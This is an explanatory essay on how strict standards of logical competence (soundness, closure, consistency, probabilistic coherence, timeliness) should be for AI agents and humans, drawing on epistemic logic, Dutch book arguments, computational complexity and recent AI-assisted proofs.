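# How demanding should standards of logical competence be for AI agents, compared with human reasoning?

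## What does it mean for an agent to reason correctly?

Logical competence is the ability to work out what follows from what one already believes, at least when the conclusion is not too hard to reach. In the literature on this subject, which spans logic, philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them, whether a person, a robot or a program. Formal theories of agents commonly start from the ideal of logical omniscience, in which an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Real agents fall short of that ideal, and philosophers disagree about how far short they can fall before their reasoning counts as defective. People who build and use AI systems face the same question when they decide what to expect of those systems.

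The question is difficult partly because "reasoning correctly" can mean several things, and an agent can do one of them while failing badly at another. Telling them apart requires a few concepts from logic, probability and the theory of computation.

### The basic concepts

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if university fees are high, only the rich enrol; fees are high; so only the rich enrol. The argument is valid even if fees are in fact low, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The step from "every swan so far has been white" to "the next swan will be white" is reasonable but invalid, because the next swan may be black. Philosophers call this looser kind of reasoning inductive.

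A proof is a series of small steps, each of which follows a fixed rule. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Two uses of it lead from "it is raining", "if it rains, the river rises" and "if the river rises, the road floods" to "the road floods". A chain of valid steps makes a valid argument, so a reader can check a long proof one step at a time. Logicians call a system of proof rules sound if it proves only valid arguments, and complete if it proves all of them.

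Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. "The shop is open" and "the shop is shut" are plainly inconsistent, but some inconsistencies are harder to see. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) contrasts the open contradiction between "p" and "not p" with the hidden one in "p", "if p then q" and "not q", where any two of the beliefs are consistent but all three together are not.

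A set of beliefs has deductive closure if it contains everything that follows from it. If someone believes "Ann is in Paris and Bob is in Rome" but does not believe "Bob is in Rome", their beliefs are not closed.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.7 for rain is coherent only if its credence for no rain is 0.3.

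### What a conclusion costs

Suppose an agent believes p1 and nine conditionals, "if p1 then p2", "if p2 then p3", and so on up to "if p9 then p10". It must decide whether p10 is true. For example, p1 might be that it rains heavily in the hills, and p10 that a certain cellar floods. Here, "if p then q" rules out only the case in which p is true and q is false.

An agent can reach the answer by applying modus ponens nine times. Even if the conditionals are in no particular order and the agent has to search for the next one at each step, it needs at most 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45 checks. It can also write out the full truth table for the ten propositions, which has 1,024 rows, and check that p10 is true in every row where all ten beliefs are true (there is only one). Both methods are correct, and with only ten propositions a computer would finish either in an instant.

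For a chain of a hundred propositions, searching for the links takes at most 4,950 checks. The truth table has about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

The first method runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, in this case the square. The second takes exponential time, with the number of steps doubling for every proposition added. Computer scientists usually equate feasible computation with polynomial time, and Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the gap is often so wide that it amounts to a difference in kind. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. For the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, the fastest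 method Aaronson could cite takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Searching blindly for a proof 1,000 symbols long means trying 2^1000 strings, which no computer could finish before the stars burned out. Aaronson grants that the dividing line is a rule of thumb. An algorithm that took 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be faster than one that took n^10000, though the algorithms people actually use seldom have running times like these.

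The chain takes little computation because of its simple shape. Checking whether an arbitrary set of statements is consistent is much harder, and the problem arises in practical tasks such as scheduling conference sessions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, all known methods for the general problem resort to searching through a number of cases that grows at least exponentially. So the same logical demand may be easy to meet for one set of beliefs but practically impossible for another of the same size.

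### Five demands

People who call an agent logically competent may have any of five standards in mind: soundness, closure, consistency, coherence and timeliness.

Soundness means that the agent draws only valid inferences. In the example, it may conclude p2 or p10, but not p11, which doesn't follow from anything it believes. An agent that infers nothing is therefore sound. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, notes the same gap in formal models that equate what an agent knows with what its internal algorithm can compute, since the algorithm may be sound without ever outputting "Yes". Cherniak describes an agent that deduces "p and p" from "p", then "(p and p) and p", and so on indefinitely. Every step is valid, but the agent never reaches p2. Soundness also doesn't protect an agent from false premises, from which it can soundly derive further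 falsehoods. As a rule for all thinking, soundness would be far too strict, because it would rule out the inference about swans and most of what anyone concludes in a day. It makes sense for conclusions that the agent presents as deductions.

Closure means drawing all the valid inferences, which demands far more. The agent must believe p2 through p10, but also "if p3 then p8", "p10 or pigs can fly", and everything else that follows. Even if logically equivalent sentences count as one, ten propositions allow 2^1024 different claims. Exactly half of them, a number with 308 digits, follow from the agent's ten beliefs, and the agent needed only one. Closure also doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs, since an agent that believed every sentence, including contradictions, would have a closed set of beliefs.

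Consistency requires much less in this case. The ten beliefs could all be true, so the agent is consistent even if it never considers p10. It becomes inconsistent if it also believes that p10 is false, perhaps because it has looked into the cellar and found it dry. The eleven beliefs cannot all be true, but any ten of them can, so an agent that checks its beliefs in smaller groups will not find the conflict. Once it does see the conflict, it has to give up a belief, and logic does not determine which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains that a person who finds a conclusion untenable may reasonably drop a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. If the agent can see that the cellar is dry, the false belief is more likely to be one of the nine conditionals.

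Coherence carries the problem over to credences. Call the uncertainty of a proposition 1 minus the agent's credence in it. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion may not exceed the uncertainties of the premises added together. For premises A1 to An and conclusion C, this comes to

cr(C) ≥ cr(A1) + ... + cr(An) − (n − 1),

where cr stands for credence. If the agent gives each of its ten beliefs a credence of 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 0.10, and its credence in p10 must be at least 0.90. It may be exactly 0.90, if the agent thinks that at most one of the ten beliefs is false and that p10 is false whenever one of them is. With 0.9 for each belief the lower bound drops to zero. The argument is as valid as before, but it no longer places any limit on what the agent may think about p10. Long chains of fairly safe premises deserve some suspicion for this reason, however faultless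 the logic.

An agent can have coherent credences but inconsistent beliefs. In the preface paradox, an author has researched a book carefully and believes each of its 300 claims, but also believes, from experience of books, that at least one of them is wrong. These beliefs are inconsistent. Yet if each claim has a credence of 0.99 and the possible errors are independent, the credence that all 300 are true is about 0.05, so the author is right to expect a mistake. Because of cases like this, quite a few philosophers no longer treat consistency as a general requirement. Coherence is also a demanding standard, since a fully coherent agent must give credence 1 to every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet proved.

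The last standard is timeliness, which means reaching the needed conclusion in time to use it. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper measure reasoning in steps, counting each application of a rule as one step. By that measure, p10 is nine steps away, and an agent with time for only five gets as far as p6. Its reasoning is sound and its beliefs are consistent, but it has not reached an answer. Soysal gives the example of a baseball outfielder who would have to spend three hours calculating where the ball will land, and concludes that this player neither knows nor believes where it will land.

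Of the five demands, only timeliness depends on what the agent needs to find out. On its own, it is also the easiest to fake. An agent that says "yes" to every question gets p10 right immediately, but it would give the same answer if the fifth conditional were missing.

### What a standard is for

How demanding these standards should be depends on what they are used to decide. One use is to decide whether something has beliefs at all. Cherniak imagines an agent who supposedly believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. The agent lives below the dam and does not want to drown, yet never concludes that the dam will break. If it never drew useful conclusions from any of its beliefs, there would be no reason to credit it with having them. This standard is low, since an agent need only make some of the inferences that seem useful to it, and forgetful or careless people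 do that every day. Some philosophers compare this role of logic to that of the rules of chess. Someone who persistently ignores those rules and shrugs when corrected is no longer playing chess, whereas a driver who ignores the traffic code is still driving.

Judging how well an agent reasons requires a higher standard. Cherniak requires the agent to make all the valid inferences that are both feasible for it and apparently useful to it, which excludes nearly everything that closure would include. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes three purposes that such standards can serve. Directives guide a reasoner from its own perspective, evaluations compare its beliefs with an ideal, and appraisals give it credit or blame. An agent that misses a consequence far beyond its abilities falls short of the evaluative ideal but may deserve no blame.

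People must also decide whether to rely on the agent. Steinberger connects this decision with appraisal, arguing that a conscientious reasoner is generally a trustworthy source of testimony. That seems right for human informants, up to a point. But someone who will act on an answer needs it to be correct and on time, and a good excuse for a wrong answer does not help them. People also rely on pocket calculators without supposing that they believe anything, so reliance does not require the agent to have beliefs.

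The agent that ran out of time at p6 shows how much the three verdicts can differ. It seems to have beliefs, since it drew five useful conclusions from them, and it may have reasoned as well as anything could at its speed. But it was too slow for the owner of the cellar, who had to know by nightfall whether to move the furniture.

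## Why do the classical definitions demand perfection, and could any physical agent meet them?

Neither of the two standard models of belief can represent the agent that got only as far as p6. One, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), treats belief as all or nothing. The other uses degrees of belief, or credences, and requires them to be coherent. In both, logical omniscience follows in a few lines of proof from how the model represents belief, without being imposed as a separate rule.

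### Belief as truth in every possible world

Hintikka described an agent's beliefs by the possible worlds they leave open. A possible world is a way things could be that settles every question. Someone who has not looked outside considers some worlds possible in which it is raining and others in which it is dry, and looking outside rules out one group. In this model, an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world the agent still considers possible.

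The cellar example has ten propositions, so it has 1,024 possible worlds if we ignore everything else. The belief that p1 is true rules out half of them. Each of the nine conditionals then halves what is left, until one world remains, and in that world p10 is true. So the agent believes p10 as soon as it has those ten beliefs. Nothing in the model represents the work of applying modus ponens nine times.

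The general argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose an agent believes A1 to An, and C follows from them.
2. By the definition of belief, A1 to An are true in every world the agent considers possible.
3. By the definition of validity, C is true in every world where A1 to An are all true.
4. So C is true in every world the agent considers possible, which means that the agent believes C.

A logical truth is true in every world, so the agent believes every logical truth too. In this model, believing a sentence also amounts to believing any other sentence that is true in the same worlds. Philosophers usually hold that mathematical truths could not have been false. If so, the model implies that anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

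Inconsistent beliefs cause a worse problem. If the agent has the ten cellar beliefs and also believes that the cellar is dry, no possible world fits all eleven. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds that fit, because there are none, so the model implies that the agent believes every sentence. Most versions of the model avoid this by requiring at least one world to fit the agent's beliefs, which amounts to requiring consistency.

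Researchers have kept the model because it is simple and useful for other purposes. It specifies which worlds Ann and Bob would each consider possible in any given world, so one can work out whether Ann believes that Bob believes it is raining. Economists use such models to analyse games, and computer scientists use them to analyse communication between machines. In many of those problems, agents have little information but can easily work out what follows from it, so it does little harm to assume that they believe every consequence of their beliefs. Hintikka knew that people miss some of these consequences, and later logicians have weakened the model, for example by adding impossible worlds or by limiting the number of inference steps.

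### Belief as probability

The second model has three axioms: no credence is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. The second axiom is half of logical omniscience, and the other half follows from the axioms with a little algebra.

Two logically equivalent sentences, A and B, must have the same credence. Exactly one of A and "not B" must be true, so their credences add up to 1. The credences of B and "not B" also add up to 1, so A and B have equal credence.

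Now suppose that C follows from A. For example, A might be "Ann is in Paris and Bob is in Rome" and C "Bob is in Rome". C can be true together with A or without it, and these two possibilities exclude each other. Since C follows from A, "A and C" is equivalent to A. Therefore

cr(C) = cr(A) + cr(C and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so cr(C) is at least as high as cr(A). An agent that is certain of A must therefore be certain of its consequence C. By the rule about adding up uncertainties, an agent that is certain of each of several premises must also be certain of anything they jointly entail.

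Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis, which has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, but it had no proof until November 2026. Because it follows from the axioms of mathematics, a coherent agent that was certain of those axioms in 1859 would already have had credence 1 in it. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found the modern theory of rational choice under uncertainty, admitted in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory.

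Both models have this trouble because they attach beliefs to sets of possible worlds, and a sentence matters only through the worlds in which it is true. People can learn from a difficult proof that one set of worlds lies inside another, but an agent in these models always knows this already. In a passage that Aaronson uses as the epigraph to an essay on complexity, Alan Turing called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind along with the fact. Turing granted that the assumption is often very useful, but thought people too easily forget it is false.

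### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that coherence is a standard of rationality, and not just a convenience, comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed it separately in the 1920s and 1930s. The argument is that an agent with incoherent credences will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose an agent's credence in a sentence is the price it considers fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true, and that the agent will buy or sell at that price. If its credence in some logical truth is 0.6, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from it for 60p. The ticket is certain to pay £1, so the agent loses 40p.

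Suppose next that the agent has credence 0.8 in A, "Ann is in Paris and Bob is in Rome", but only 0.5 in C, "Bob is in Rome". The bookmaker sells it a ticket on A for 80p and buys from it a ticket on C for 50p. The agent is now 30p down, and three things can happen:

| Where they are | Agent collects on A | Agent pays out on C | Agent's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann in Paris, Bob in Rome | £1 | £1 | loses 30p |
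| Ann elsewhere, Bob in Rome | nothing | £1 | loses £1.30 |
| Bob not in Rome | nothing | nothing | loses 30p |

The agent could gain only if A were true and C false, which is impossible.

The addition rule works the same way. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the agent has credence 0.3 in each but 0.5 in "A or B". The bookmaker sells it the two separate tickets for 60p in total and buys the combined ticket from it for 50p. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 10p whatever happens. If its credence in "A or B" is 0.7, the bookmaker makes the opposite trades. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse, that if an agent's credences are coherent, no finite set of bets at its own prices can guarantee it a loss.

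Critics reply that nobody has to take such bets, and that losing money is a different failing from having irrational beliefs. Defenders usually answer that the bets only reveal a fault in the agent. The agent in the table values one ticket above another that pays whenever the first does, which is odd even if nobody offers it a bet. This seems a good answer when the agent can easily see the connection between the tickets.

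The Dutch book argument is less convincing when the connection is hard to see. Suppose that in 2025 an agent had credence 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis and sold a bookmaker a 90p ticket that pays £1 if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, it is true in every possible world, so the bookmaker was certain to make 10p. But there was no known proof, so any bookmaker who bought the ticket was gambling. The argument therefore supports full coherence only against bookmakers who are logically omniscient. Logical induction, a weaker standard, allows only bookmakers that run in polynomial time.

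### Cherniak's truth table

No finite memory could separately store every consequence of even one belief, since "p" entails "p or q", "p or q or r", and so on without end. A weaker reading of omniscience requires only that the agent answer correctly when asked whether a sentence follows from its beliefs, or whether its beliefs are consistent. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table always gives the answer, though working through it may take a very long time.

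Cherniak later considered a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that runs for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. He found that it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions, and nearly everyone has opinions on more unrelated matters than that. For 140 propositions there are 2^140 combinations of truth values, or about 1.4 × 10^42. Using current figures for the size of the proton, the machine would need about 250 billion years to check them all, roughly eighteen times the age of the universe.

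The same propositions form only 9,730 pairs, which the machine could check almost instantly. But checking pairs would miss conflicts like the one in the cellar.

Better hardware helps little. A machine twice as fast can handle only one more proposition in the same time. A quantum computer running the best general search method, which Lov Grover published in 1996, would reduce the number of steps for 140 propositions from 2^140 to roughly 2^70, or about 10^21. But with 280 propositions, it would need 2^140 steps.

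Cherniak's figures apply to only one method, which is often a poor one. If the 140 propositions form a chain like the one in the cellar example, an agent can get from the first to the last in at most 9,730 checks. If the beliefs instead fall into fourteen groups of ten propositions, with no belief connecting one group to another, the whole set is consistent exactly when each group is. The agent then needs only fourteen small tables, with a total of 14,336 rows. But an omniscient agent needs a method that works for every set of beliefs, however the propositions are connected.

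### Consistency and validity in propositional logic

Computer scientists call the consistency problem for propositional logic SAT, short for satisfiability. If a set of sentences is consistent, you can show this by pointing to a row of the truth table where they are all true, which anyone can check quickly. SAT therefore belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

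In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Leonid Levin reached an equivalent result independently. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it means looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems are of the same kind, including colouring a map with three colours and planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. An agent that could quickly detect every inconsistency in its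 beliefs could therefore also find the 300 friends quickly.

An argument is valid exactly if its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. Teaching notes from the University of Miami give the example of an argument from "if p then q" and "p or q" to "p and q". The truth-table row in which p is false and q is true proves this argument invalid, because it makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Proving an argument valid requires showing that no such row exists, and nobody knows a form of evidence for this that is always short. Propositional validity is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in coNP, the class of problems in which the answer "no" has quickly checkable evidence.

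Strictly speaking, an agent can meet the classical definitions with little computation by being dogmatic. Suppose it picks one row of the truth table at random and believes, with credence 1, every sentence that is true in that row. Its beliefs are consistent and deductively closed, and its credences are coherent. It can also evaluate any sentence quickly, using the truth values it has chosen. But it will be wrong about roughly half of the basic propositions. The task becomes hard when the agent's beliefs must also fit its evidence, because it then has to find a row in which everything it has learned is true, which is the consistency problem again.

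Coherence allows for doubt, but it can require more computation than consistency does. Suppose an agent treats 140 propositions as independent and gives each a credence of 0.5. Its credence in a complicated sentence built from them must equal the number of truth-table rows in which that sentence is true, divided by 2^140. To state the credence exactly, the agent has to count those rows, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow recalls Seinosuke Toda's theorem that an agent able to count solutions quickly could also quickly solve every problem in a hierarchy built on top of NP.

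### The present state of P versus NP

If P and NP are different, no method checks consistency in polynomial time for every set of sentences. Most computer scientists believe they are different (Basu and Sabin 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), but as of early December 2026 nobody has published a proof either way. Fortnow considers this question the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled.

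Two recent results bear on the question but don't settle it. The first concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every statement joins three propositions, or their negations, with "or". For a quarter of a century researchers worked with the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n propositions, where c is a fixed number above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm works whenever the length of the statements has a fixed limit, and that its running time grows more slowly than any such exponential but faster than any polynomial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of all known methods as at least exponential is therefore out of date for statements of this form.

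The discovery makes no difference to any actual agent, because no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything other than exhaustive search. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 propositions and statements.

The second result, from November 2026, concerns an algebraic version of the question. OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different. These classes are the analogues of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The result does not carry over to P versus NP, because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than such calculations. Fortnow judged on the blog Computational Complexity that P versus NP is still far out of reach for both people and machines.

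Aaronson agrees on which answer is right and disagrees only about how soon anyone will prove it. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) responds to another OpenAI result from the same week, which established a minimum amount of computation for multiplying large matrices. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than a proof that P and NP differ, and now feels, as Basu and Sabin quote, that a proof that they differ "is not far".

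### Sentences about everything

Propositional logic cannot express the connection between "every bridge in the valley is closed" and "the old stone bridge is closed". First-order logic can, because it has words for "all" and "some". It is the usual language for formal mathematics, but it makes logical omniscience impossible rather than just difficult.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic has a complete set of rules, so every valid argument has a proof. A computer can therefore list all strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a proof, and eventually find a proof of any valid argument. If the argument is invalid, however, the search may go on forever. An agent that has not found a proof, however long it has searched, still does not know whether one exists.

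In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that no other method can close this gap. Turing's reasoning starts from the fact that some computer programs eventually stop while others run forever. If someone had a tester that could always tell which, one could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester would be wrong about this program, so no perfect tester exists. But one can describe any program in first-order premises that entail "the program stops" if and only if it does stop. A method that always decided validity would therefore also be a perfect tester, so no such method exists.

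No program can correctly answer every question about what follows in first-order logic, no matter how fast it is or how much time and memory it has. If, as most scientists assume, no physical process can compute what a program cannot, then no physical agent can either. A physical agent can only keep adding consequences to its beliefs for as long as it lasts.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel asked a more modest question about how long a machine would need to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Blind search can always settle this, but it takes exponential time. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, machines could completely replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no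 point in thinking further about the problem. Asking whether the time could be limited to some fixed power of n amounts to asking whether P equals NP.

### When the proof itself is too long

The difficulty discussed so far is finding an answer. Some valid sentences may also have no proof short enough to write down, in which case even an agent that never made a false start could not finish writing one.

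In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as any way of writing proofs that establishes all the valid propositional sentences and no others, provided that a computer can check each proof in polynomial time. They showed that NP and coNP are the same class if and only if some proof system has a short proof of every valid sentence, where "short" means no longer than a fixed power of the sentence's length. If every valid sentence has a short proof, that proof is quickly checkable evidence of validity, which is what NP requires. Conversely, if such evidence always exists, it counts as a proof.

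Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, every possible proof system leaves some valid sentences with only very long proofs. This would also defeat the old hope for a notation like the one Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined in the *Tractatus*, so clear that one could recognise logical truths just by looking at them. Carapezza and D'Agostino (2010), in *Logic and the Myth of the Perfect Language*, connect the failure of that ideal with Cook's theorem. If people could quickly translate sentences into such a notation and quickly read off the answer, they could decide validity in polynomial time.

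Logicians have unconditional results for particular proof systems. One widely used system, resolution, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". To prove a sentence by resolution, one assumes its denial and derives a contradiction. By the pigeonhole principle, for example, if eleven pigeons sit in ten holes, at least two share a hole. Denying this in propositional logic takes 110 propositions, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 statements: eleven that each pigeon is in some hole, and 550 that no two pigeons are in the same one. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof that such statements are inconsistent grows exponentially with the number of holes.

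A child can see by counting that eleven pigeons do not fit into ten separate holes, but resolution has no convenient way to count. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary textbook systems, which allow modus ponens with sentences of any complexity, have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle. He built formulas that express the number of pigeons and used them to count within the logic.

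Which conclusions an agent can feasibly reach therefore depends a good deal on its rules of inference. A conclusion that takes impractically many steps with one set of rules may take fairly few with another. So Haken's theorem doesn't show that the pigeonhole principle is hard, and an agent that misses the principle shouldn't be excused merely because it reasons by resolution.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

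These results about time concern the worst case. Complexity theorists measure a method by the longest time it takes on any input of a given size, so a single hard input at each size makes a method count as slow. The results also describe how running time grows as problems get larger without limit, which implies little about any particular problem with 140 propositions.

In practice, programs called SAT solvers often handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of propositions or more, and engineers use them to check the designs of computer chips. The dominant technique, conflict-driven clause learning, begins by guessing the truth value of one proposition and working out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new statement that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, which can eliminate a vast number of rows of the truth table at once. In Computational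 Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of OpenAI's new algorithm will ever beat SAT solvers.

The solvers work essentially by resolution, so Haken's theorem applies to them, and without special additions they get stuck on fairly small pigeonhole problems. Industrial problems are easier because they have structure. Everyday beliefs probably have structure too, since what someone thinks about the cellar has few connections with what they think about the French Revolution.

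The answer to P versus NP only loosely determines what agents can do in practice. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P and NP could differ while solvers and neural networks still handled the problems people care about perfectly well. The same gap between theory and practice has appeared with Gödel's question about finding proofs. If P equalled NP, a computer could in theory efficiently find every proof that is not too long. Nobody has shown that P equals NP, yet AI models now find proofs of major theorems, which Fortnow admits he failed to imagine in 2022. So although the theorems rule out an agent that always sees what follows, they leave room for agents that see much more of it than people do.

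### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a proof is far easier than finding it, because the work of checking depends on the proof's length, not on how many other proofs someone might have tried first. Similarly, anyone can check a Sudoku solution in a minute, even if it took an hour to find.

A proof can still be long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to study Pythagorean triples, sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They proved that if one colours every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some triple must be all one colour. A truth table for the problem would have 2^7825 rows, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, but a computer could check it.

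The Riemann hypothesis is a more recent case. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove a generalised form of it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a proof checker. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, and no one could have predicted how much longer the search would take. Once the file existed, checking it only required running a program.

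An agent that cannot achieve deductive closure can therefore still meet a strict standard of soundness for the conclusions it presents as proved, as long as it has checked a proof of each one. In the cellar example, this means reading nine steps. If nobody has found a proof, the agent has nothing to check and must still decide what to do about the furniture.

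## Is an agent at fault for missing a standard it cannot reach?

Many philosophers still defend logical omniscience, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, as an ideal of rationality, even though no physical agent can achieve it. Their critics reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and some add that believing every consequence would be a bad idea even for an agent that could do it.

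### Ought implies can

The simplest argument against requiring omniscience relies on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates it with Abe, who is pinned under a ten-ton truck, and Beth, who is nearby. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say she ought to, though she probably ought to phone for help.

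Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, sets out the same argument for logic in order to reject it:

1. If rationality requires omniscience, people ought to be omniscient.
2. If people ought to be omniscient, they can be.
3. People cannot be omniscient.
4. So rationality does not require omniscience.

The third step is hard to dispute, so a defender of omniscience has to challenge the first or the second. Smithies points to people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They cannot give up the belief, but it is still irrational. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee made a similar point in 1985. Suppose a mother has seen overwhelming evidence that her son committed a crime, but is psychologically unable to accept it. Her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty.

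These cases show that one person's inability doesn't change what rationality requires. They are weaker evidence that rationality can require what nobody could ever do, since most people could meet the standards in both examples. A teacher can reasonably set a standard for an A that this year's class won't reach, but not one that requires proving that 0 = 1.

A better reply uses Steinberger's distinction between evaluating beliefs and blaming the believer. Suppose you lend your bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to work. Someone who judges acts only by their results will call the loan wrong, but nobody would blame you for it. Similarly, an agent that misses a very remote logical consequence can fall short of an ideal without being at fault. Which failures an agent can be blamed for depends on the agent. A logic student can fairly lose marks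 for failing to derive a formula with rules the class has covered, but not for failing an exercise that needs next term's material.

That answers the objection only if omniscience is the right ideal to measure agents against. Some ideals make little sense, such as a marathon time of zero, and a runner who finishes in three hours has not fallen three hours short of perfection.

### What kind of ideal is omniscience?

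Robert Stalnaker asked in 1991 what kind of idealisation omniscience is. It may be like the frictionless slope in a physics textbook, a false assumption that makes other things easier to study. Yap's *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* takes this view of the logic of knowledge, treating its models as descriptions and not as rules for how agents should behave. If that is right, an agent that misses a consequence differs from the idealised model but is not at fault.

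The comparison helps economists study how traders respond to private information, but it works badly when the subject is reasoning itself. Stalnaker pointed out that deductively omniscient agents have no use for deduction, so a model that assumes omniscience leaves out the activity we want to understand.

Stalnaker defended the model by attributing people's apparent failures of logic to other causes. He suggested that minds are fragmented, so that information available for one purpose may not be available for another. The owner of the cellar might believe that it is raining in the hills when choosing a coat, and believe the nine conditionals when talking to the plumber, without ever combining them. Each fragment could be deductively closed even though the whole mind is not. For mathematics, Stalnaker proposed that someone who doesn't know a theorem is ignorant of a fact about language, namely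 that a certain sentence expresses a necessary truth.

*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* argues that this strategy fails unless minds are fragmented in an extreme sense. The cellar example suggests one difficulty, since someone can have all ten beliefs written on a single sheet of paper, understand every word, and still need a minute to get to p10. It is hard to see what fragment or what fact about language they were missing. The philosopher Schwarz notes that the standard probabilistic model treats all of an agent's information as instantly accessible, and that it is not obvious whether a more realistic model could avoid this assumption.

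The other possibility is that logical omniscience really is a norm. David Christensen defended this view in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) with a story about two hikers. Kelly and Cherry both know that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger. Kelly also knows that she is near a grizzly cub, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry doesn't know where Kelly is. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has made a mistake in her thinking. Christensen argued that an agent who made no mistakes of Kelly's kind would be logically omniscient.

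The story is a reply to Richard Foley, who objected in 1993 that if logical omniscience is an ideal of rationality, knowing every fact about the world should be one too. Cherry's ignorance shows why it isn't. Smithies supports the contrast by imagining a demon that makes false things seem true. Someone deceived about their surroundings could still be perfectly rational, but someone to whom contradictions seem true could not. On Smithies's account, experience justifies beliefs about the world, while the logical facts themselves justify beliefs in logical truths. If the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then on this view people in 1859 already had conclusive justification for believing that it follows from the axioms of mathematics, though none of them could use it.

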